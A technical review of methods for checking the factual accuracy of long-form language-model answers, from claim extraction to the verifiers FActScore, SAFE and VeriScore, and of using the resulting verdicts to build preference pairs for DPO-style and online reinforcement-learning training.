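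| Self-contained claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest is the capital of Hungary. | Encyclopedia entry | Supported |
| Budapest lies on the Danube. | Encyclopedia entry | Supported |
| Budapest dates from 1873, when Buda, Óbuda and Pest merged. | History of the city | Supported |
| The Chain Bridge in Budapest opened in 1859. | Pages that give 1849 | Contradicted |
| Ferrymen in Budapest opposed the Chain Bridge. | Nothing relevant | Undecided |

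Splitting a response into claims rarely distorts its meaning. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand. Only one misstated the original response, and 13 were unclear without their context. *VetScore* (2026), a fact-checker for veterinary answers, had problems, most of them minor, in 11 of 120 passages.

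The list of claims extracted from a response can change from one run to the next. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran one pipeline twice on the same responses and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. The same response can therefore get different scores.

### From verdicts to a score

The simplest score is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports:

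precision = supported claims / all extracted claims

The Budapest response has a precision of 3/5, or 60%. Every claim has equal weight, so the wrong date lowers the score as much as the undecided claim about the ferrymen.

Precision alone favours short answers. A model that writes only "Budapest is the capital of Hungary" scores 100%. Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's precision on biographies fell from about 94.5% when they asked for 100 words to 90.5% when they asked for 500. Some pipelines therefore add a measure of recall, which is low when a response contains few supported claims:

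recall = min(supported claims / *K*, 1)

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*K* is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. If *K* is 10, the Budapest response has a recall of 0.3 and an F1@10 of 0.40, while the one-sentence answer has an F1@10 of 0.18. The choice of *K* is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers often use the median number of claims in the responses they are comparing, so adding another model to the comparison can change every model's score. Amatya and colleagues found that such changes shifted F1@*K* by more than 0.1 for identical responses.

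These scores are given to each claim separately, whereas the labels for mathematics in earlier sections mark everything after the first mistake as wrong. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that scoring claims separately works better for facts. They put errors such as a wrong date of birth into the opening sentence of GPT-4o's biographies and had the model continue. The precision of the opening sentences fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but later sentences were about as accurate as before (91.2% compared with 90.8%). Most facts in a biography don't depend on the subject's date of birth, so a mistake about it is no reason to reject the other claims.

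### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three pipelines have shaped most later work. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the precision score above and tested it on biographies. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (2024), checked claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. Later that year, *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) checked only claims that evidence could plausibly settle.

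| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | Everything in the response | Everything, followed by a relevance filter | Only verifiable claims |
| Making claims self-contained | No separate step | Rewrites each claim | Reads neighbouring sentences during extraction |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google results, five searches per claim by default | Up to ten Google results from one search |
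| Score | Precision | F1@*K* | F1@*K* |

Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". SAFE also split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, which gave that sentence too much weight in the score. Annotators who compared SAFE's claim lists with VeriScore's preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

Min and colleagues had people check the claims in model-written biographies against Wikipedia. InstructGPT's precision was 42.5% and ChatGPT's was 58.3%. The average scores from their best automatic versions of this check were within two percentage points of the human averages. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out in an average, so a pipeline can rank models well and still be unreliable on individual claims. A training method that rewards individual claims needs the verdict on each claim to be right.

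Zhao and colleagues tested verdicts on 786 individual claims from biographies against the majority vote of three people with full internet access. FActScore's verdicts matched the majority vote on 70.0% of claims and SAFE's on 84.5%. FActScore's figure was lower mainly because it uses narrow evidence. For example, Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's page does. The researchers' own pipeline, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and searches the web only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. Its verdicts matched on 89.3% of claims. BAFE cost $0.07 and took seven minutes per response, compared with $0.49 and almost 29 minutes for SAFE.

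The best audit of VeriScore is from October 2026. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts, and VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%. Most of its mistakes were rejections of claims that did have support. Where the two people agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

All of these pipelines do much worse on specialist claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on sentences from AI-written research reports in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. SAFE judged 55.9% of them correctly and VeriScore 52.5%. The published results imply that about 60% of the sentences were supported, so accepting every sentence would have been more accurate than using either pipeline. Both pipelines read only short search-engine snippets, but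 the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a whole paper.

Huang and colleagues' own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the documents and generates follow-up questions about them. It scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1, at about $1.16 per claim, and 87.2% with GPT-5. Its lead over other verifiers may be somewhat inflated, because experts had revised the benchmark's labels after seeing evidence from earlier verifiers, including DeepFact-Eval. But it also did well on two older benchmarks made without it, scoring 84.6% and 82.0%.

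Speed matters if a developer wants to check every response during training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cuts VeriScore's time from two minutes per response to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains a small model to extract and judge all the claims in roughly one pass. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes another pipeline, FaStFact, which skips the search when the model is confident about a claim. That saves money, but those claims are then checked only against the model's own knowledge.

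### What a pass establishes

Verifiers can check a claim in ways other than searching the web, and what their approval means depends on what they consult. The table shows how the wrong date for the Chain Bridge could pass five kinds of check.

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | How the error could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model with a supplied document | The document supports the claim | The document also gives 1859 |
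| Model judge with search | The retrieved pages support the claim | The top results repeat the mistake |
| Calculator or code run | The result follows from the inputs | 2026 − 1859 = 167, so the bridge is "167 years old" |
| Exact match of a quoted passage | The words appear in the document | The quotation leaves out "Many guidebooks wrongly say that" |
| Agreement among the model's own samples | The model gives the answer consistently | All ten samples give 1859 |

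These are the meanings of a correct pass. An entailment model or a judge can also misread its evidence.

An **entailment model** reads a document and a claim, and predicts whether the claim is grounded, meaning that the document supports it. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to label a claim ungrounded if the document contradicts it or doesn't settle whether it is true.

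*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared such verifiers on examples from 14 benchmarks, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts. MiniCheck, a specialised model with 7 billion parameters, scored 81.2, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.0 without special training. MiniCheck did noticeably worse on claims that required combining several facts.

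Seo and colleagues first had to repair the benchmarks, because they found that 6.7% of the 1,749 examples had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the claim called a football team the "Red Devils" while the document called it "United". Only a reader who knows that both names mean Manchester United will see the document as supporting the claim. MiniCheck ranked second of nine verifiers before the repairs and fifth afterwards.

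*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) describes two other kinds of document check used in summarisation research. One generates questions from a summary and tests whether they have the same answers in the source document. The other measures how similar the summary and source are, either in their words or in a numerical representation of their meaning. Similarity is a weak test of whether a date is correct, since "opened in 1849" and "opened in 1859" are almost identical.

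**Model judges with search.** A judge's verdict can be wrong because the search found the wrong pages or because the judge misread the right ones. In *FineVerify* (2026), human reviewers checked 118 verdicts from GPT-5-mini against the pages the search had retrieved and agreed with 114. This shows that the judge usually read its evidence correctly, but not that the evidence was complete or true.

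News claims are harder to check. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge that could search the web with professional fact-checkers on about 300 claims. The judge had a macro F1 of 0.69 and was much better at confirming true claims than at identifying false ones. The fact-checkers often disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many disagreements were about how strict to be, such as how much evidence is enough to say that "most states" hold some view.

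**Calculators and code.** A calculator is the most reliable of these verifiers but also the narrowest, because it checks only arithmetic. If the model enters 1859 as the opening year instead of 1849, the subtraction is correct but the age is ten years too low. To verify the age, a pipeline has to check the year against a source, check that subtracting the years is the right calculation, and then check the arithmetic. Similarly, a program can run without errors and still compute the wrong quantity, and passing a set of tests shows only that it does what those tests require.

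**Exact matching.** A simple text search can confirm that a quotation is genuine, if it allows for differences in spacing and punctuation, but not that the quotation supports the claim beside it. Min and colleagues found that citations were about as common in the Perplexity sentences that Wikipedia supported (36.0%) as in the others (37.6%). Yang and colleagues add a language model to catch aliases that exact matching misses.

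**Agreement among samples.** A developer can ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree, which requires no outside evidence. Disagreement is a useful warning, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Agreement is weaker evidence because a model can repeat a misconception every time. Yao and colleagues asked questions repeatedly and found that consistency and accuracy can differ widely. Some training methods still reward self-agreement, or treat how often facts occur together in a text corpus as a sign of truth.

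### Why most flagged claims can be true

The share of a verifier's warnings that are right depends on how common false claims are, as well as on the verifier's accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and the verifier catches 80% of the false claims but also flags 10% of the true ones. It then flags 80 false claims and 90 true ones, so fewer than half of its warnings are right.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
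|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 flagged claims are false, or 47%. The general formula is:

share of flagged claims that are false = *fc* / (*fc* + (1 − *f*)*a*)

Here *f* is the share of all claims that are false, *c* is the share of false claims that the verifier catches, and *a* is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. Reducing false alarms raises the share of flagged claims that are actually false far more than catching more errors does. If the verifier caught every false claim, that share would rise only from 47% to 53%. If it instead wrongly flagged only 1% of true claims, the share would rise to 90%.

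As models make fewer false claims, a larger share of a verifier's warnings are false alarms. Wilde and colleagues' judge labelled 4.3% of claims from Claude Opus 4.7 as false and 0.85% of those from GPT-5.5, when both models had access to web search. At those rates, only 26% of the example verifier's warnings would be right for Claude Opus 4.7, and 6% for GPT-5.5. Their judge flagged under 5% of each model's claims, so it must raise far fewer false alarms than the example verifier.

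In the example, 97.6% of the accepted claims are true, compared with 90% of all claims before the check. The verifier is therefore useful for choosing which claims to keep, but a developer who deleted everything it flagged would lose more true claims than false ones.

The errors also distort scores. The example verifier accepts 830 claims, giving a precision of 83% instead of 90%. For a better model with 5% false claims, it would give 86.5% instead of 95%. It still ranks the two models correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 5 points to 3.5. A reward based on its verdicts would similarly favour true claims on average, but the signal would be weaker and noisier than the labels suggest.

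### Missing evidence

Most claims that fail a search-based check fail because the search found too little evidence to decide them. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left about 42% undecided. For example, the researchers searched at length but found nothing for or against the claim that Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. VeriScore combines contradicted and undecided claims into a single "unsupported" category, so in this sample only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims had evidence against them.

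Whether a missing source should count against a claim depends on the task. In their survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that lack of support is itself a failure when a response must rest on a supplied document. In an open search, it shows only that the search found no support. They recommend keeping "unknown" as a separate verdict and not treating it as favourable.

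In practice, pipelines often have to classify undecided claims as either correct or incorrect, and their rules differ. VeriScore counts an undecided claim as unsupported, while the fact-checkers in NewsBench marked a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it. The Budapest response would score 60% under VeriScore's rule and 80% under NewsBench's, even with the same findings for every claim.

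The choice of source has a similar effect. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long responses, and the models' ranking changed. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. A model trained on such checks would probably learn to make well-documented claims rather than obscure ones, whether or not the obscure ones are true.

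### Outdated and wrong sources

A search can also find a relevant passage that is false, and a model that repeats it will be wrong even though its source supports the claim. Min and colleagues found an example in Wikipedia's coverage of Sajid Nadiadwala, the director of the film *Kick*. A table correctly listed one award for a debut director, but the text mentioned "various" awards and cited a news article that didn't support this.

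Huang and colleagues also object to checking a research report only against its own citations. A cited paper may be outdated, disputed, or selected because it agrees with the report. Their verifier searches the wider literature instead, but this won't reveal an error that the whole literature shares.

Citing credible sources doesn't guarantee accurate claims. In Wilde and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 cited the most credible sources among four models, but only 58.9% of its responses were free of claims that the judge labelled false, compared with 91.1% for GPT-5.5, which cited less credible sources.

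Claims about things that change over time are also difficult to check. A statement that a bridge is closed for repairs can be true one month and false the next. Wilde and colleagues give their judge the date of the response so that it can assess each claim by what was known then. This avoids penalizing the model for later changes, but a developer who reuses the verdict in later training may reinforce a statement that has since become false.

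Human experts can't always tell whether a claim is true. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with doctoral-level training to check reports in their own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Since 120 of the 143 were false, many of the mistakes must have been false claims that the specialists accepted. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing evidence from increasingly capable AI verifiers, which suggests they were much better at judging evidence they were given than at finding it themselves.

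### A judge with the same gaps

A judge without documents may share the errors of the response it grades. Min and colleagues measured the effect of documents by having ChatGPT judge biographies with and without passages from Wikipedia.

| Model that wrote the biographies | Human score | ChatGPT without passages | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |

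When ChatGPT judged its own claims from memory, it accepted nine in ten, but Wikipedia supported fewer than six in ten. Retrieval removed most of this overestimate. These models are years old and current ones store far more facts, but the problem remains for claims about facts the judge hasn't learned. Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model is missing different facts, and models trained on much the same text may be missing many of the same ones.

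### Claims the model takes back

A reasoning model might write that the Chain Bridge opened in 1859, continue for several paragraphs and then correct the year to 1849. A pipeline that splits the text into claims will extract both dates and count one as false. VeriScore's extractor reads at most one sentence after the one it is processing, so it could take account of a correction in the next sentence but not a later one.

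A claim that a response later retracts should still count in the check if a developer is about to train on the response, because models can learn false statements from rewarded responses even when the text retracts them. A reader who only wants to know what the response finally asserts should ignore the retracted claim.

A correction may also be incomplete. Yu and colleagues distinguish between accepting a correction and recovering the right outcome. If the model changes the year to 1849 but still gives the bridge's age in 2026 as 167, the age is still based on the wrong year. To catch this, a verifier has to find and recheck every later statement that relied on that year.

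## How checked answers and steps become preference pairs

One simple way to train a model on the verdicts from a fact check is to turn them into preference pairs and use direct preference optimization (DPO). The developer samples and checks the responses once, before training starts, so even a slow verifier is practical.

### The DPO loss

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model. A response's log-ratio is the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the response likelier. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for one pair as:

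margin = β × (log-ratio of chosen response − log-ratio of rejected response)

loss = −log σ(margin)

Here σ is the logistic function, and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference model. Suppose the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −1, which makes it about 0.37 times as likely. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 and the loss is about 0.55.

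| Situation | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| The example above | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Both responses have become less likely | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| The rejected response has gained | −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

The weight is σ(−margin), so pairs that the model ranks wrongly have more influence on the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, it can fall while a true response becomes less likely, as long as the false response's probability falls by a larger factor.

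The DPO loss comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on human preferences, in which developers train a reward model, then train the language model to maximise its score minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model. The best model under that objective gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio between the model's probability and the reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers one response to another is the logistic function σ of the difference in their rewards. The prompt term cancels in that difference, which leaves the DPO loss and removes the need for a separate reward model.

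Nothing in the loss refers to truth. Whether DPO makes a model more accurate depends on how the developer builds the pairs.

### Ranking whole responses

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced the basic method in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. For training, they sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They scored each response with FActScore, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and paired it with every other response to the same prompt. They marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred and dropped ties, so ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs.

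Another score needs no documents. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of the 20 answers that matched the most common one. If 15 answers were "the cello", the score was 0.75, even if the biography said he played the flute. The method therefore favours responses on topics where the model answers consistently, and consistency is only indirect evidence that the claims are true.

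The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect facts per response from Llama-2-7B. The starting model had already learned to imitate sample responses.

| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

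Training on pairs ranked by FActScore reduced errors and increased the number of correct facts. Because FActScore had both ranked the pairs and measured these results, Tian and colleagues had people check responses from the older Llama-1 model against Wikipedia. They rated 84.6% of the facts in its biographies correct after training, up from 58.2%, and 83.8% of the facts in its medical answers, up from 66.2%. But GPT-4 judged the trained model less conversational in 77.5% of 40 comparisons, and one example biography gave accurate facts out of chronological order.

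### Training on selected sentences

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its sentences' log-ratios. If a chosen biography has nine true sentences and one false one, DPO therefore pushes all ten up. It also pushes down every sentence in the rejected biography, including the true ones. The fact check identified the false sentences, but the preference label doesn't include that information.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, use sentence-level labels both to choose preference pairs and to compute the loss. A model called ANAH-v2 labels each sentence as true or false. The response with the highest share of true sentences becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest share becomes the rejected response. The loss includes only the true sentences of the chosen response and the false sentences of the rejected one. The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions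 and tested it on 177 questions about other topics, and also on biographies.

| Model | Test questions, judged by ANAH-v2 | Test questions, judged by FActScore | Biographies, judged by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% |
| Tian and colleagues' method | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% |
| DPO without the mask | 68.4% | 23.4% | not reported |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% |

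The headline gain of 28 points was measured with the same model that labelled the training sentences. FActScore, which was not used in training, shows a gain of about 6 points on the same questions. By either measure, most of the gain comes from ordinary DPO, and about a third comes from the mask.

On biographies, the model scores higher partly because it writes less. Incorrect facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Tian and colleagues' method kept more correct facts (15.9) but also left more errors (24.0).

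### Pairing two possible next steps

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compares individual steps. Both steps in a pair follow from the same problem and the same correct opening steps, but the chosen step is correct and the rejected step is wrong. The method applies the ordinary DPO loss to these two steps only. The tool-use benchmark ToolComp supplies similar pairs, each made of a wrong step and its rewrite.

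Lai and colleagues raised accuracy on the MATH dataset by almost 3 percentage points for models with more than 70 billion parameters, using about 10,000 pairs and fewer than 500 training steps. Qwen2-72B-Instruct reached 70.8% on MATH and 94.0% on GSM8K. These figures measure final answers, so they don't show how many false steps remained.

Three responses to the river question show what each design rewards. Response A gives Budapest and then the Danube, B gives Bucharest and then the Danube, and C gives Budapest and then the Tisza.

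| Design | Pair | Training pushes up | Training pushes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer over wrong answer | B over C | Bucharest, Danube | Budapest, Tisza |
| Higher fact-check score | A over B | Budapest, Danube | Bucharest, Danube |
| Higher fact-check score | A over C | Danube | Tisza |
| Mask-DPO | A over B | Budapest, Danube | Bucharest |
| Mask-DPO | A over C | Budapest, Danube | Tisza |
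| Step-DPO | First sentences of A and B | Budapest | Bucharest |
| Step-DPO | Second sentences of A and C, after "Budapest" | Danube | Tisza |

An answer check can produce the worst pair in the table, B over C, which rewards the false capital and penalises the true one. A fact-check score avoids this because B and C tie, with one true sentence out of two each, and Tian and colleagues' method drops ties. Ranking A over B as whole responses still penalises B's true sentence about the Danube, which follows the false one about Bucharest, whereas Mask-DPO leaves the true sentence out of the penalty.

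When A is preferred to C, both responses open with the same sentence, so that sentence's log-ratios cancel and whole-response DPO has the same effect as Step-DPO. Step-DPO's advantage comes when the openings differ in wording or the responses continue after the mistake. Mask-DPO counts the sentence about Budapest only in the chosen response, so the log-ratios no longer cancel and training reinforces the true capital.

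Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO discards useful information in the other steps. Their method keeps whole solutions but weights each step by its score *r* from a PRM:

weight of step *i* in the chosen solution = exp(γ*r*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γ*r*ⱼ)

In the rejected solution, −γ replaces γ, so the steps with the lowest scores get the most weight. This method outperformed DPO and Step-DPO on mathematics benchmarks. But the weights are never zero, so a false step in a chosen solution still gets some reinforcement. If the PRM scored B's two sentences 0.3 and 0.9 and γ were 1, the sentence about Bucharest would get 35% of the total weight.

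A pair of steps is only as informative as the labels used to create it. Step-DPO relies on GPT-4 or people to find the first mistake. Xu and colleagues label every step of a solution correct if its final answer is right, so their step scores come from outcome-based feedback. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) builds its version of Step-DPO with Monte Carlo labels. These could mark the Bucharest sentence as correct, and a developer might then use it as the chosen step.

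### Why the chosen response should come from the model itself

To get accurate chosen responses, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, let Llama-2-7B consult documents while writing biographies, but training on those responses made the model less accurate.

| Model | FActScore | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no documents | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Original model, with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
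| DPO, both responses written without documents | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, chosen response written with documents, rejected without | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The model trained on the more accurate responses made far more errors when it wrote without documents. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in those responses that the model had never learned. Training rewarded it for stating such details, and it made them up when it had no documents.

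Gu and colleagues saw the same effect with Mask-DPO. When the chosen responses came from the model with a reference document in its prompt, training lowered its score on the test questions from 49.2% to 39.4%. Pairs sampled from a different model, InternLM2-7B, raised the score to 59.4%, and pairs from the model's own unaided responses raised it to 77.5%. Lai and colleagues also found that steps the model generated itself worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4. DPO on factual pairs therefore seems to work mainly by making a model more likely to give the better responses among those it can already produce, and it's a poor way to teach new facts.

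### How factual pairs can shorten answers

More accurate responses tend to be shorter, because leaving out a false statement raises precision and removes text. Length therefore helps predict which response in a pair is preferred, and DPO can lower its loss by shortening answers without making their claims more accurate.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues filtered their pairs to prevent this. They first had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct imitate its own most accurate responses to about 3,000 questions, each with written reasoning before the answer. For another 4,000 or so questions, they sampled ten responses each and scored them with VeriScore. From the 45 possible pairs per question, they kept the one with the largest gap in precision that met two conditions:

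- The chosen response's precision was more than 10 percentage points higher.
- The chosen response's length was within 10% of the rejected response's length.

They dropped questions with no such pair, which left 3,700 pairs.

The length-matching filter seems to have kept the model's answers from becoming much shorter. Averaged over six benchmarks of long answers, the model made 25.7 supported claims per response after DPO, up from 23.5, and precision rose from 45.0% to 67.8%. But the filter didn't prevent less helpful answers. When GPT-4o compared the two models' responses for helpfulness, it preferred the trained model's only 37.8% of the time.

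Other results also suggest that the effect depends on the data. Tian and colleagues paired responses without a length filter, and Llama-2 wrote biographies with slightly more facts after training on their FActScore pairs. Lin and colleagues found that training on pairs ranked only by factual accuracy shortened a 70-billion-parameter model's biographies by about 5% but lengthened its answers to general factual questions by about 23%.

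### Online reinforcement learning with a combined reward

DPO learns from a fixed set of responses. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new ones, and the verifier scores them as training goes on. Chen and colleagues compared their DPO model with one trained online by GRPO, starting from the same imitation-trained model. The reward for each response was:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*

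*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. *B* is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer over the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

The relevance term is there because a model can be accurate and detailed without answering the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

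The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitation only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO: precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
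| GRPO: precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO: precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO: all three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO: all three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues' main model was rewarded for precision and relevance, but not for detail. It was about as precise as the DPO model, made about 13% more supported claims, and had a much higher win rate. It made about half as many unsupported claims per response as the original model (10.8 instead of 22.1).

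Some of this difference came from the reward rather than from online training. The DPO pairs ranked responses by precision alone, while the main GRPO model was also rewarded for relevance. GRPO with only the precision reward had a win rate of 43.5%, 5.7 points above DPO, and adding the relevance reward raised it by another 10.9 points. About two-thirds of the gap therefore came from the relevance reward, and DPO might have closed much of it if its pairs had been ranked by both precision and relevance.

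Rewarding precision alone did not make the online model's answers less detailed, contrary to the usual worry. One reason may be the +1 in the denominator of the precision reward. An answer whose only claim is supported earns 0.5, while an answer with nine claims, all supported, earns 0.9. The formula also gives "I am not sure" a reward of 0, the same as an answer whose claims are all false, so it doesn't encourage a model to admit ignorance.

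VeriScore checked only the final answers, so an accurate answer would earn full reward even if the reasoning before it contained a false statement, as in the experiments by Atmakuru and Goyal. VeriScore, with different underlying models, also provided the final precision figures, and Chen and colleagues had no human checks of accuracy. The online method used 40 processors for training and sampling and another 32 for fact-checking, while the DPO run used 16.

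### Accuracy and following instructions

Training for helpfulness can work against training for factual accuracy. Lin and colleagues trained one version of Llama-2-70B on pairs ranked by how well responses followed instructions, another on pairs ranked by factual accuracy, and a third on both. The win rates below are against the version trained only on instruction-following pairs, measured on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

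| Pairs used for DPO | Win rate | FActScore on biographies | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Instruction-following | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Factual accuracy | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Both, after factuality-aware imitation | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Training on instruction-following pairs made biographies about 22% longer and added more than twice as many incorrect facts as correct ones. Training on pairs ranked for accuracy reduced errors, but the model followed instructions less well than one trained on the instruction-following pairs. Training on both kinds largely avoided this trade-off.

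FLAME, the method in the last row, also changes the imitation stage before DPO. The model first classifies each instruction as needing a factual answer ("Please give me a brief history of coffee") or not (a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon). For factual instructions, it imitates its own earlier responses, because human-written ones may contain facts it hasn't learned. For other instructions, it imitates human-written responses. FLAME then creates accuracy pairs only for factual instructions and discards any pair whose responses differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale of instruction-following.

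The FLAME model gave less detail when it probably knew little. Asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the ordinary DPO model wrote a long biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one. The gain was modest, though, because more than half of the FLAME model's claims in biographies were still unsupported.

Lin and colleagues also tried combining the two scores into one before choosing pairs. Compared with making separate pairs for each goal, this produced nearly twice as many pairs (6,340 instead of 3,315), but it didn't noticeably improve accuracy and slightly lowered the win rate.

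### Preferences for the less accurate response

Ordinary preference data can reward false statements, because people often like fluent, confident answers. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the capital of Australia. An annotator may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the plain answer "Canberra". Training on that preference with DPO then makes the model more likely to give the false answer.

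Their method, F-DPO, changes such pairs in two ways. GPT-4o-mini first labels each response as factual or not. If the chosen response is not factual and the rejected one is, the method swaps them. It then adds a penalty to the loss for every pair with a factual chosen response and a non-factual rejected one:

loss = −log σ(β × (difference in log-ratios − λ))

For all other pairs, λ is 0 and the loss is the same as in DPO. In the main experiments, λ is 100 for the penalised pairs. With a β of 0.1 and a difference of 3, as in the earlier example, the penalty raises the pair's weight in the update from 0.43 to almost 1. The weight stays close to 1 until the difference approaches 100, so these pairs keep nearly full influence throughout training.

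The researchers took pairs from a public preference dataset and added artificial ones, in which a language model had inserted errors into correct answers. They then trained seven models on 45,000 pairs. For four of these models, the table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy, on questions held back from the training data and on AlpacaEval.

| Model | Before | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
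|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

On the held-back questions, standard DPO raised the rate of low scores in five of the seven models. F-DPO lowered it in all but Gemma-2-2B. The penalty helped more than the swapping in most of the models where the researchers tested the two separately. For Qwen3-8B, swapping alone lowered DPO's rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, the penalty alone lowered it to 15.0%, and the two together lowered it to 8.4%.

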